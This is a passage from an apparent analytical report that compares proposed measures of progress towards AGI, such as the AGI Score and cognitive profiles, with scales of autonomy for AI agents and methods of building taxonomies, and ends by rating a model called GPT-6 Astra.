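and GPT-4 would score 21. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing a model's whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back. That comparison fits their adding up rather badly, because a sum lets a strong part make up for a weak one. If a model's score were simply its lowest domain score, both models would have got zero.

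These scores are now out of date, because OpenAI has since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, quote 27 and 57 per cent as signs of rapid improvement and give no newer scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, also takes its model's scores from the 2025 paper. The lack of newer scores is a little surprising, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests so that anyone could grade a system by hand. They expected different graders to arrive at different totals.

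Astra could probably earn the adaptation point that GPT-5 missed, though it is only one point in a hundred. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their adaptation test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles on which Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the puzzles as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Better reasoning alone wouldn't be enough to earn the ten points for long-term storage. For those, a model has to learn names, stories or procedures and recall them in a new session, without searching for them, after about 48 hours' worth of other experience.

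### Percentiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues propose a *cognitive profile*, which shows how a system compares with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. They don't combine the results into an overall score.

Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes knowing how sure to be of an answer, and executive functions include planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several building blocks at once. Burnell and colleagues present the list as a starting point. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

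They propose measuring a system in three stages:

1. Test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty and vary in format and difficulty. They should also stay private, so that developers can't have trained the system on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma.
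3. For each faculty, work out the percentage of people the system outperforms.

Suppose a thousand adults take the tests, and an AI system outperforms 930 of them at reasoning, 610 at memory and 180 at learning. Its profile is then the 93rd, 61st and 18th percentiles. From this profile, an employer can see that the system may do well at a familiar job but struggle when the job changes.

Getting one percentile per faculty still requires combining the results of many tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding them up or using a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. They also want each result to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because an AI's performance can vary widely when it repeats the same task. Weighting is still a problem here, though a smaller one than in the AGI Score.

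Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles: a system may be below the human median on at least one of ten faculties, above the median on all ten, or at the 99th percentile on all ten. They write that a system above every median would match "at least 50% of the human sample".

This is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in $2^{10} = 1024$ would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but probably still far below half. Being above the median on all ten is therefore a considerably harder standard than being as capable as a typical adult, though few people would be worse at everything than a system that met it.

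The paper profiles only hypothetical systems because Burnell and colleagues thought the available tests weren't good enough to rate real ones. The tests had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the best ones were public, so models might have seen the answers. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework on 17 March 2026, they launched a competition to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

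In November, Google DeepMind released a test called Humanity's First Exam. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, reports that it checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when someone repeats or slightly changes them. This is relevant to the uncertainty from repeated attempts, but the test doesn't profile the ten faculties. A full profile would also need the human sample, which is likely to be the slow and expensive part.

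### The two lists side by side

Only one pair of names is close to a match, reasoning, and even there the contents differ.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Closest match in Burnell and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | Knowledge is one kind of memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | Reading is an input, writing an output |
| Mathematics | Reasoning, problem solving | Not a separate faculty |
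| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition | Four faculties share its contents |
| Working memory | Executive functions | Not part of the memory faculty |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory | Acquiring something and keeping it are separate |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory, executive functions | Producing many ideas counts as mental flexibility |
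| Visual processing | Perception, problem solving | No points for producing images |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation | Hearing is an input, speech an output |
| Speed | None | Measured separately, across all the faculties |

The 2025 paper covers some of the 2026 faculties only in scattered tests. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for attention, although their task of finding a face in a crowded picture requires it. They test metacognition mostly indirectly, by penalising made-up answers and checking whether a model notices that a text doesn't contain the answer to a question. For social ability, they test whether a model can work out what someone believes, recognise a facial expression and predict what would upset people. Burnell and colleagues add cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception.

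Burnell and colleagues also include control of a body or robot as a kind of output, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from the faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections, though they want evaluators to record response times. Under their scheme, a model that takes an hour to name the larger of two numbers could still have a flawless profile, but Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct points for the delay.

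The lists differ partly because they come from different branches of psychology. Factor analysis starts from differences in people's test scores, so it can identify an ability only if a test measures it and people vary at it. Burnell and colleagues also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which makes it easier to include abilities such as noticing one's own mistakes. But their ten faculties don't come from a single theory. Burnell and colleagues never mention Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, though they list fluid reasoning as a kind of problem solving and cite a 1943 article by Raymond Cattell.

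### Whether the later paper was fair to the earlier one

Burnell and colleagues mention the 2025 paper once in their text, citing it and a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, as examples of earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI. They then write that existing efforts don't cover "the full breadth of human cognition" and lack robust comparisons with people.

The complaint about breadth is only partly fair. The 2025 paper has little on metacognition and negotiation, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that it isn't exhaustive. But it covers an unusually wide range, from logic and calculus to keeping a musical beat, and it includes speed, which Burnell and colleagues' later list of faculties doesn't. They also leave touch and smell for a later version, so neither paper covers the "full breadth". A reader who knew the 2025 paper only from the complaint would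 think it much narrower than it is.

The complaint about human comparisons is better founded. Hendrycks and colleagues use human reference points, such as the 5.83 per cent of words people get wrong when transcribing clear speech. But these figures come from different studies of different people, and the standard changes from test to test. A model gets its points for speed by matching the average well-educated adult, but it must reach the 90th percentile for full marks on induction. For science, it needs the top grade on two American exams that school students take for college credit, which often means beating about 80 per cent of those who sat the exam.

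Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered everything they test, not merely someone with a degree. But they report no person's AGI Score, so a reader can't tell whether a well-educated adult would get 95 or 70. That is an awkward gap in a definition that uses such an adult as its standard. Aguilera Briones examines the claim that AI had reached AGI by outperforming a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim uses the same reference class as the 2025 paper, but on evidence from 2024 and 2025 it failed under the paper's approach, which requires being good at all ten domains.

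Burnell and colleagues propose a better comparison, but they hadn't carried it out when they published. They don't mention that the 2025 paper had working tests and scores for two real models, or that it, like theirs, divided general intelligence into ten parts. Leaving this out makes their approach look newer than it was.

The similarity isn't good evidence that Burnell and colleagues took their list from the earlier paper. They knew about that paper by 16 March 2026, the date on their own copy of their paper, which appeared two months before the arXiv version. But the contents of the two lists differ a great deal, and both groups could draw on the same textbooks. Because the Google DeepMind project had several dozen contributors, it may well have started before October 2025, though no published document shows when.

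A short mention is not unusual either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI accurately in a single sentence. They credit psychology much more thoroughly, matching nearly every test to the CHC ability it comes from. Burnell and colleagues cite sources for almost every small ability on their list but no source for the overall arrangement, which appears to be their own.

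### Whether tests made for people work on machines

A psychologist who gives someone a memory test can rely on decades of results from other people, which show what else tends to accompany a high or low score. The same score may mean something different for a machine.

CHC theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and AI systems may not vary in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for storing new memories, a combination that would be very rare in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which a variety of AI abilities rose with the computing power used in training. This could mean that machines have something like general intelligence, or larger models may have learned more about everything. Neither explanation would show that AI abilities divide into the same ten groups as human abilities.

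The two papers disagree about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human division between working memory and long-term memory, and three of their ten domains, worth 30 points, depend on it. Burnell and colleagues don't base their memory faculty on short-term and long-term stores, because these are mechanisms of the brain that a machine might not share. They prefer to ask how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. This seems the safer choice, since a future system might use one kind of memory for both jobs.

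The two measures also treat image generation differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give up to 3 points for producing images and videos, which they treat as a stand-in for a person's ability to imagine things. They admit that the two are different, since a person who can picture a horse may be unable to draw one. Burnell and colleagues list image generation among the abilities that AI has and people don't.

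Some tests may reward a machine for lacking a human weakness. One of the 2025 tests uses the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word's ink. They slow down when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading it. A model passes if this delay is under 90 milliseconds. A program that never reads automatically might show no delay, and would pass even if it were slow at naming every colour. Tests can also penalise a machine for a weakness people don't share. Language models receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so a model may miscount the letters in "raspberry" although it understands the word.

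A model that can search the internet may answer history questions without remembering any history. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and turn off search when they test factual memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They accept that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, and suggest giving the same tools to the people the model is compared with.

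These approaches could lead to different verdicts on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9 per cent score to the harness, the software around the model. If the harness comes as part of the product, Burnell and colleagues would have good reason to count the score as the system's own, though someone who wants to know what the model itself can do would have equally good reason to discount it.

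Human tests can still be useful for AI. A model that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, whatever the missing ability is called. But researchers need to check a test of "attention" or "reasoning" on machines before generalising from it. They could give many different AI systems several tests of each faculty and see whether results agree more within a faculty than between faculties. They could also see whether a low score for planning, for example, predicts failure on long projects at work. Burnell and colleagues expect that it would, but acknowledge that researchers still have to show it.

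## Levels of autonomy for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions such as editing files or booking flights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and programmers published at least ten scales for rating how autonomous these agents are, most of them with five or six levels.

The scales look alike but rank different things, such as the user's role, the model's control over a program, or the permission an organisation gives. The same coding agent can therefore be at the top of one scale and in the middle of another.

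### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It ranks agents by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI.

| Level | The user is an or a | What the user does | What the developer must provide | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
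| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | An agent that acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | A way to pass control back and forth | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | A way to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
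| 4 | Approver | Approves risky actions and supplies things like passwords | Requests for approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes one agent working at all five levels. Each time, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user decides what to read while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis. At Level 3, the agent does the research but asks which topics to explore further. At Level 4, it stops only for things like a login or a quick confirmation of the report's format. At Level 5, it delivers the finished report.

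Feng and colleagues wrote the levels mainly for developers but also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government institute or METR, would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it operates. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

### Program flow, independence and permission

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much the model controls what a program does. The lowest level is a "simple processor", whose output has no effect on what the program does next. A "router" chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the next level, the model picks a tool and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides the next step and when to stop, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

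The scale supports the argument in the paper's title. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face examined how values such as privacy, accuracy and safety fare as autonomy increases. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted their autonomy levels from SAE's levels of driving automation. At A.0 the system does only what a person dictates, and at A.1 it can do one task by itself. At A.2 it can do several, but the person must be ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

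Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for everything except generality, where it gets 2. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for the other two. Neither ranks above the other, because the car is ahead on three dimensions and behind on one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use these profiles to match oversight to the agent, for example with periodic reviews at autonomy level A.1 and continuous monitoring at A.4. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) uses eight dimensions.

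Nobody seems to have counted which scale people used most in 2026. Among researchers, the best candidate is the one by Feng and colleagues. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied it to 30 widely used agents, but this is weaker evidence of adoption than use by an unrelated group would be, because Feng is an author of both. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, also adopts it. Programmers seem to prefer a ladder by Steve Yegge, which gives them a number for how far they have adopted AI. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, wrote in July that people mention this scale most often, but objected that one number can't also show how well someone manages many agents at once.

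A scale from ExxonMobil adds the most to the earlier ones. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue that other scales mix up what an agent can do with what an organisation should let it do. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and permission, which they call "allowed autonomy", from A1 to A5:

- At A1, the agent does a small task when a person calls on it.
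- At A2, it only gives advice.
- At A3, it acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, unless people can reverse it or have a way to limit the damage.
- At A4, it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- At A5, it runs an operation under policies that people set in advance.

The company's reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which determines the highest permission it can have. They then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company shouldn't use the agent without redesigning it.

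### One coding agent, three settings

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that keeps logging people out of a website. The agent makes a plan, edits the files, runs tests, and tries again until they pass. It does this without asking questions, but it needs the programmer's approval before it publishes the new version. The programmer could change a setting so that the agent asks for approval before every action, or never asks.

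None of the four papers rates this invented agent, but their definitions suggest the following levels.

| Scale | Asks before every action | Edits freely, asks before publishing | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Roughly Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5, if the user can't intervene |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top level | Top level | Top level |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy only) | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 or A.5 |
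| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |

With the middle setting, the agent is "fully autonomous" on one scale and has "intermediate autonomy" on another. Mitchell and colleagues put any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, and this one does so whenever it tests a change. Elsewhere in the paper, they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, the agent would be a multi-step agent, one level down, if it can run code only in a sealed-off copy of the website. They also describe systems that keep some human control as semi-autonomous, which fits an agent that needs approval. Anyone who wanted to ban the top level would have to choose between these definitions, since the broadest one would probably cover many ordinary coding tools.

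Zheng and colleagues give the first two settings the same permission level because they consider edits reversible. Their example is a coding agent that saves its changes in version control. Even the third setting could stay at A3 if somebody supervises the agent and can undo every release. But if a release might leak customers' passwords, the agent would need A4, because restoring the old version wouldn't undo the leak.

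The third setting also exposes a gap in the levels by Feng and colleagues. At Level 5 the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. An agent that never asks for anything but accepts a correction halfway through is too independent for Level 4, and it doesn't fit Level 5 because the user can still correct it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension is hard to apply to any of the settings. They distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the AI affects the outside world only through people. When the programmer approves each release, the environment is arguably mediated. An agent that publishes by itself fits none of the three, because it changes a real website, which is neither a simulation nor a physical object, without a person in between.

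The test that Feng and colleagues propose can also give a different level from their definitions, because the result depends on where the evaluator ends the task. The evaluator first runs the agent without help, then allows approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The least help with which it succeeds determines its level. If the task ends when the bug is fixed, the coding agent never reaches the point where it must ask for approval, so it passes as Level 5. If the task includes publishing, the same agent gets stuck without approval and is rated Level 4.

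### Why a higher level needn't mean a better agent

The programmer in the example changes the agent's autonomy by changing a setting, while its abilities stay the same. On three of the four scales, a company could therefore raise its agent's level by removing a request for approval, without making the agent any more advanced.

A level also describes a particular use of an agent, not the model inside it, much as SAE rates a car's features separately. Staufer and colleagues found that many products covered several levels. They rated ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4, and HubSpot's Breeze agents at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer was setting them up and at Level 5 once they ran automatically. They based these ratings on public documents and demonstrations, not systematic tests. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) avoids such ranges in its scale for medical AI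 by rating one action in one workflow at a time. The same hospital system could then be at a high level for sending appointment reminders and a low one for prescribing drugs.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. A program that does calculations in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy but little agency. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. The levels don't reliably show how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself may seem riskier than one that needs a person's approval to do so, but the risks are similar if the person simply clicks "yes".

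Capability still matters, because an agent that can't plan will do badly if its user leaves it alone for a week. The disagreement is over how strictly capability limits autonomy. Zheng and colleagues set a ceiling for each capability level, so a program that only recognises patterns (C1) can't go above A1, where it acts only when a person calls on it. Spam filters fit this rule awkwardly, because they recognise patterns but sort millions of emails without anyone calling on them, and few people would object to that. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases because they accept that a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

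Feng and colleagues develop the idea of autonomy as a choice much further than earlier work, with controls and examples for each level, but they weren't the first to have it. In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already written that greater capability only makes higher autonomy possible and that people may still prefer less. Feng and colleagues are less than fair to that paper when they write that powerful capabilities can make agents effective at every level of autonomy, and "not just the higher ones, as suggested by prior frameworks". They cite Levels of AGI as one of those frameworks, along with work by Mitchell and colleagues.

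### Same words, different meanings

Google DeepMind's 2023 autonomy table names the AI's role and Feng and colleagues name the user's role, but two of the names are the same.

| How the work is divided | Google DeepMind: the AI is a or an | Feng and colleagues: the user is a or an |
|---|---|---|
| The person leads and the AI does small parts | Tool (1) | Operator (1) |
| The person leads and the AI does substantial work when asked | Consultant (2) | Operator (1) |
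| They work as partners | Collaborator (3) | Collaborator (2) |
| The AI leads and the person advises | Expert (4) | Consultant (3) |
| The AI leads and the person only approves | Expert (4) or Agent (5) | Approver (4) |
| The AI works alone | Agent (5) | Observer (5) |

"Collaborator" means much the same in both scales, since both parties to a collaboration are collaborators, but the level number differs. "Consultant" has opposite implications, because whichever of the AI and the user is the consultant, the other is in charge. A manager who tells staff to keep their agents "at consultant level" could get either arrangement. Google DeepMind also uses "agent" as the name of its top level, whereas Feng and colleagues apply the word to systems at all five of their levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that compares such scales, notes that most systems people now call AI agents are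 not fully autonomous.

Level codes are as unreliable as level names, because the same code can mean different things in different scales. At ExxonMobil, an A2 agent may only give advice. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for controlling what agents may do, an A2 agent may carry out a consequential action once a person has approved it. Liu and Liu use A2 for medical systems that prepare an action for a person to authorise, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.2 covers a range of automated tasks. Of these four, the authorization scheme comes with a warning that its levels are not universal.

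Converting one scale into another is risky even for people who know both well. Staufer and colleagues required agents in their index to have "intermediate autonomy", which is level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. They equated A.3 with Level 2 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, but Level 3 looks like a better match. An A.3 system performs most tasks independently and relies on a person for critical decisions. Similarly, a Level 3 agent "plans and executes most tasks" and consults the user, whereas at Level 2 the user and the agent share the work.

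Another scale, published by Mirsky in 2025, treats asking for help as an ability. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that uses it, a Level 3 agent must recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The coding agent asks before publishing only because a setting requires it to, so it might not get past Level 2.

### Who cites whom

| Paper | Other agent scales cited | Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | SAE's driving levels | Older automation scales |
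|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, February 2025 | Five proposals from 2024 | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, April 2025 | Mitchell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A 2016 review of them |
| Feng and colleagues, June 2025 | Mitchell and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, July 2026 | Feng and colleagues | Not in their introduction | Yes | Not in their introduction |

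Mitchell and colleagues wrote too early to cite the other three. They state that they adapted their levels from a December 2024 blog post by Aymeric Roucher and colleagues at Hugging Face, and thank Roucher for contributing to the paper. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Mitchell and colleagues only for the argument against full autonomy, not for the levels.

Feng and colleagues don't cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose paper came out two months before theirs. The newest research papers they cite are from February 2025, so they had probably written most of the text by April. The two scales also rank different things, and nothing suggests that one came from the other. By February 2026 Feng certainly knew the earlier paper, because the index he co-wrote uses both.

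Feng and colleagues credit Google DeepMind's 2023 paper as their starting point and say they borrow its "human-centered" view of autonomy. They don't mention that two of their five role names also appear in that paper. The omission is minor, since both names are ordinary words and a reader who follows the citation will find them.

Other scales borrow openly from the driving levels. *Data Agents* (2026) has six levels for AI that manages and analyses data, and names SAE's standard as the inspiration. Dan Shapiro's scale for programming with AI runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark software factory", as summarised by Willison (2026) in *The Five Levels*. Another blog post, also called *The Five Levels*, quotes Shapiro crediting the levels that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published in 2013. But Shapiro's scale has six levels, like SAE's, while NHTSA's had five. Shapiro may have been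 thinking of SAE's version, which the US government adopted later.

Porter, Calinescu and Lim trace the idea of ranking automation to a scale for factory floors in the 1950s, about two decades before Sheridan and Verplank wrote about undersea robots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites Sheridan and Verplank, SAE, and Google DeepMind before adopting the levels by Feng and colleagues, so it gives a fuller history of those levels than the paper that introduced them.

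## How the scales were made and how exactly they classify a system

None of the eight scales in this table combines a fixed public test with somebody who has recognised authority to apply it.

| Scale | Purpose | Makers | Method | What it ranks | Threshold | Named test | Who rates | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE's driving levels | Shared terms for engineers, lawyers and the public | Committee of an engineers' association | Adapted a German scheme | How much of the driving the system takes on | Role that the design leaves to the driver | None | Manufacturer | Committee issues new editions |
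| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Shared terms for progress and risk | Eight researchers | Drew six principles from nine definitions | Performance and generality | Percentile of skilled adults on "most" tasks | None | Nobody in particular | Researchers revise their paper |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Trigger safeguards | Company | Began with an analogy to biosafety | Dangerous abilities | Description without a pass mark | None fixed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company issues new versions |
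| OpenAI's five levels | Track progress towards AGI | Company leaders | Unpublished | Kind of work | A phrase or two | None | OpenAI | Possible after feedback |
| OECD's indicators | Inform governments | Experts in AI and psychology | Reviewed tests, filled gaps with judgement | Nine human abilities | "Most aspects" of a description | For some abilities | Expert groups | Planned updates |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Make a definition of AGI testable | 33 researchers | Shortened a theory of human abilities | Ten domains | Pass marks on small tests | Yes | Anyone | Left to the researchers |
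| Burnell and colleagues | Measure progress towards AGI | Google DeepMind researchers | Reviewed research on the mind | Ten faculties | Percentile of a sample of adults | Incomplete | Not settled | Researchers call the list a starting point |
| Feng and colleagues | Help developers choose an agent's autonomy | Three researchers | Reasoned from the user's role | The user's involvement | Least help with which the agent succeeds | A procedure without set tasks | An outside body, if one agrees | Left to the researchers |

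Companies use their scales to make decisions, so it is clear who decides, but they don't specify the tests exactly. Researchers tend to specify the tests but not who decides. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, set pass marks down to the number of errors in a card-sorting game, but nobody has to accept the result. This may be because a fixed score could force a company to stop work over a flawed test, while researchers can publish a pass mark without committing anyone to act on it.

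SAE's scale is the easiest of the eight to apply, because manufacturers can look up in their own plans what they intended.

### A method for building taxonomies

Biologists and sociologists have long studied how to build classifications. In information systems research, which deals with how organisations use computers, the work was largely ad hoc, as Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, concluded from a survey of 73 papers in that and neighbouring fields. They proposed a method that goes roughly like this:

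1. Choose a purpose, and from it a *meta-characteristic*, the broad feature from which all the others must follow. Someone who wants to classify computers by power would look at the processor and memory. Someone interested in how people use them would look at the user interface.
2. Decide in advance which conditions will end the process.
3. Do a round of classification. With many examples but little theory, start from the examples and look for features that separate them. With theory but few examples, start from concepts and then look for objects that fit.
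4. Check the conditions. If the taxonomy fails any of them, do another round, perhaps from the other direction.

Nickerson and colleagues say a taxonomy should be a set of dimensions, with every object having exactly one characteristic in each. They list eight objective conditions for stopping. For example, the last round must not have added, merged or split any dimension, and every characteristic must apply to at least one object. Five more conditions are matters of judgement: the taxonomy should be concise, separate objects well, cover the whole field, leave room for additions and help explain what it classifies. For conciseness, they suggest five to nine dimensions may be about right.

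The rule against empty categories is awkward for capability scales, because the people who write them want to include levels that no system has reached, so they can see what is coming. Applied strictly, the rule would have deleted every general level above Emerging from Google DeepMind's grid in 2023, including the one that Morris and colleagues thought best matched AGI. The formal method suits the lower levels, which have examples, better than the upper ones.

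Wissuchek and Zschech faced this problem in their 2025 typology of agentic AI. They preferred an older approach by the sociologist Kenneth Bailey, which allows for types that don't exist yet, and used rounds "similar" to those of Nickerson and colleagues in only one phase. They began with four conditions for agency: a system interacts with its surroundings, works without direct control, adapts, and pursues goals. They then collected features from twelve recent papers on AI agents and described an ideal agent, in ten dimensions, that had the extreme form of each feature.

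Then they looked for overlaps among the dimensions. They made self-evaluation part of reasoning, dropped memory as a separate dimension because a system can have several kinds at once, and merged the range of actions with interactivity. They gave each of the seven remaining dimensions four levels, called non-agentic, basic, sophisticated and general intelligence, and described the last as speculative.

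Next, Deep Research, an AI tool from OpenAI, collected 43 AI systems, placed them on the scale and suggested changes, while the two researchers checked its references and reasoning. It mainly suggested adding an eighth dimension, for how a system deals with ethical and social norms. Later rounds changed only names and details. Nickerson and colleagues look for this kind of stability before stopping, but here it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the tool was reviewing its own earlier answers.

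Wissuchek and Zschech also offer a simpler version with two groups of four dimensions, one for how a system thinks and one for how it acts on its surroundings. They add up the level numbers, from 0 to 3, and count 6 points or more as high. Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which automate repeatable office tasks, scored

$$2+0+1+2=5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1+1+2+2=6,$$

so they are low on thinking and high on acting, which makes them "task agents". If they could break a task into steps, they would gain one point for reasoning and become "complex agents", like OpenAI's Operator, which scored 8 and 6. Because the levels are only ordinal, the eight separate ratings are more trustworthy than the two totals.

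None of the eight scales in the opening table seems to have been made with the formal method. The OECD's project comes closest. Its team stated a purpose, reviewed theories as well as tests, tried the vision scale on 120 applications and asked a second group to look for gaps. But the team set no public conditions for stopping and released the beta with inconsistencies it knew about.

Morris and colleagues made one pass from concepts to examples. They placed DALL-E 2 at a level that didn't follow from their own rule, so under the formal method they should have done another round. SAE and Anthropic did revise their schemes over several years, after people had used them. If Anthropic had checked for overlaps, it might have separated a model's dangers from the company's precautions a year earlier.

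Feng and colleagues also reasoned mainly from concepts. Their levels are mutually exclusive only for a particular use of an agent, not for a whole product. Hendrycks and colleagues adopted a theory that others had built from data about humans rather than AI systems. OpenAI has published nothing about its method.

Using a formal method doesn't guarantee a careful result. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that 77 per cent of the taxonomy projects it examined had used the 2013 method, but only 48 per cent made their ending conditions clear. The method also adds little precision, since it can show that two categories overlap but not whether "most tasks" means 51 or 95 per cent.

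### Rating GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for checking how exactly the scales classify a system, because Huang and Brockman announced after Astra's release that AGI had arrived, but didn't name a test for it. The AGI Society therefore compared Astra's results with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over the decades.

Much of the comparison relies on evidence about models other than Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which tests whether a machine can create something that its design doesn't explain, the Society cites results from earlier GPT models. It also mentions OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model found that proof, and Astra put it into formal language and checked it, so anyone rating Astra should credit it only with the checking.

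OpenAI has published many exact scores for Astra, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. None of these converts directly into a level. Placing the FrontierMath score on Google DeepMind's grid would require knowing how many skilled mathematicians would score lower and how much weight mathematics carries among all cognitive tasks.

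On 96 per cent of the puzzle levels in ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. On OpenAI's release page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently it learns. Google DeepMind's Competent level requires performance at or above the median for skilled adults, so Astra would probably qualify on this one task if the people tested were comparably skilled. A comparison with the median isn't enough to tell whether Astra also reaches the 90th percentile, the threshold for Expert.

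Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC Prize's test, depending on the software around it, and neither score establishes whether it is AGI. The test gives precise scores but has no pass mark for AGI, and ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove it.

| Scale | Verdict on Astra | What a better verdict would need |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's driving levels | Not applicable | A car |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | At least Emerging | A list of tasks, a pass share and results from skilled adults |
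| OpenAI's safety thresholds | Critical for cybersecurity | Confirmation by outsiders |
| OpenAI's five levels | None published | Definitions longer than a phrase |
| OECD's indicators | None published | A new expert review |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None published | Somebody to run the tests |
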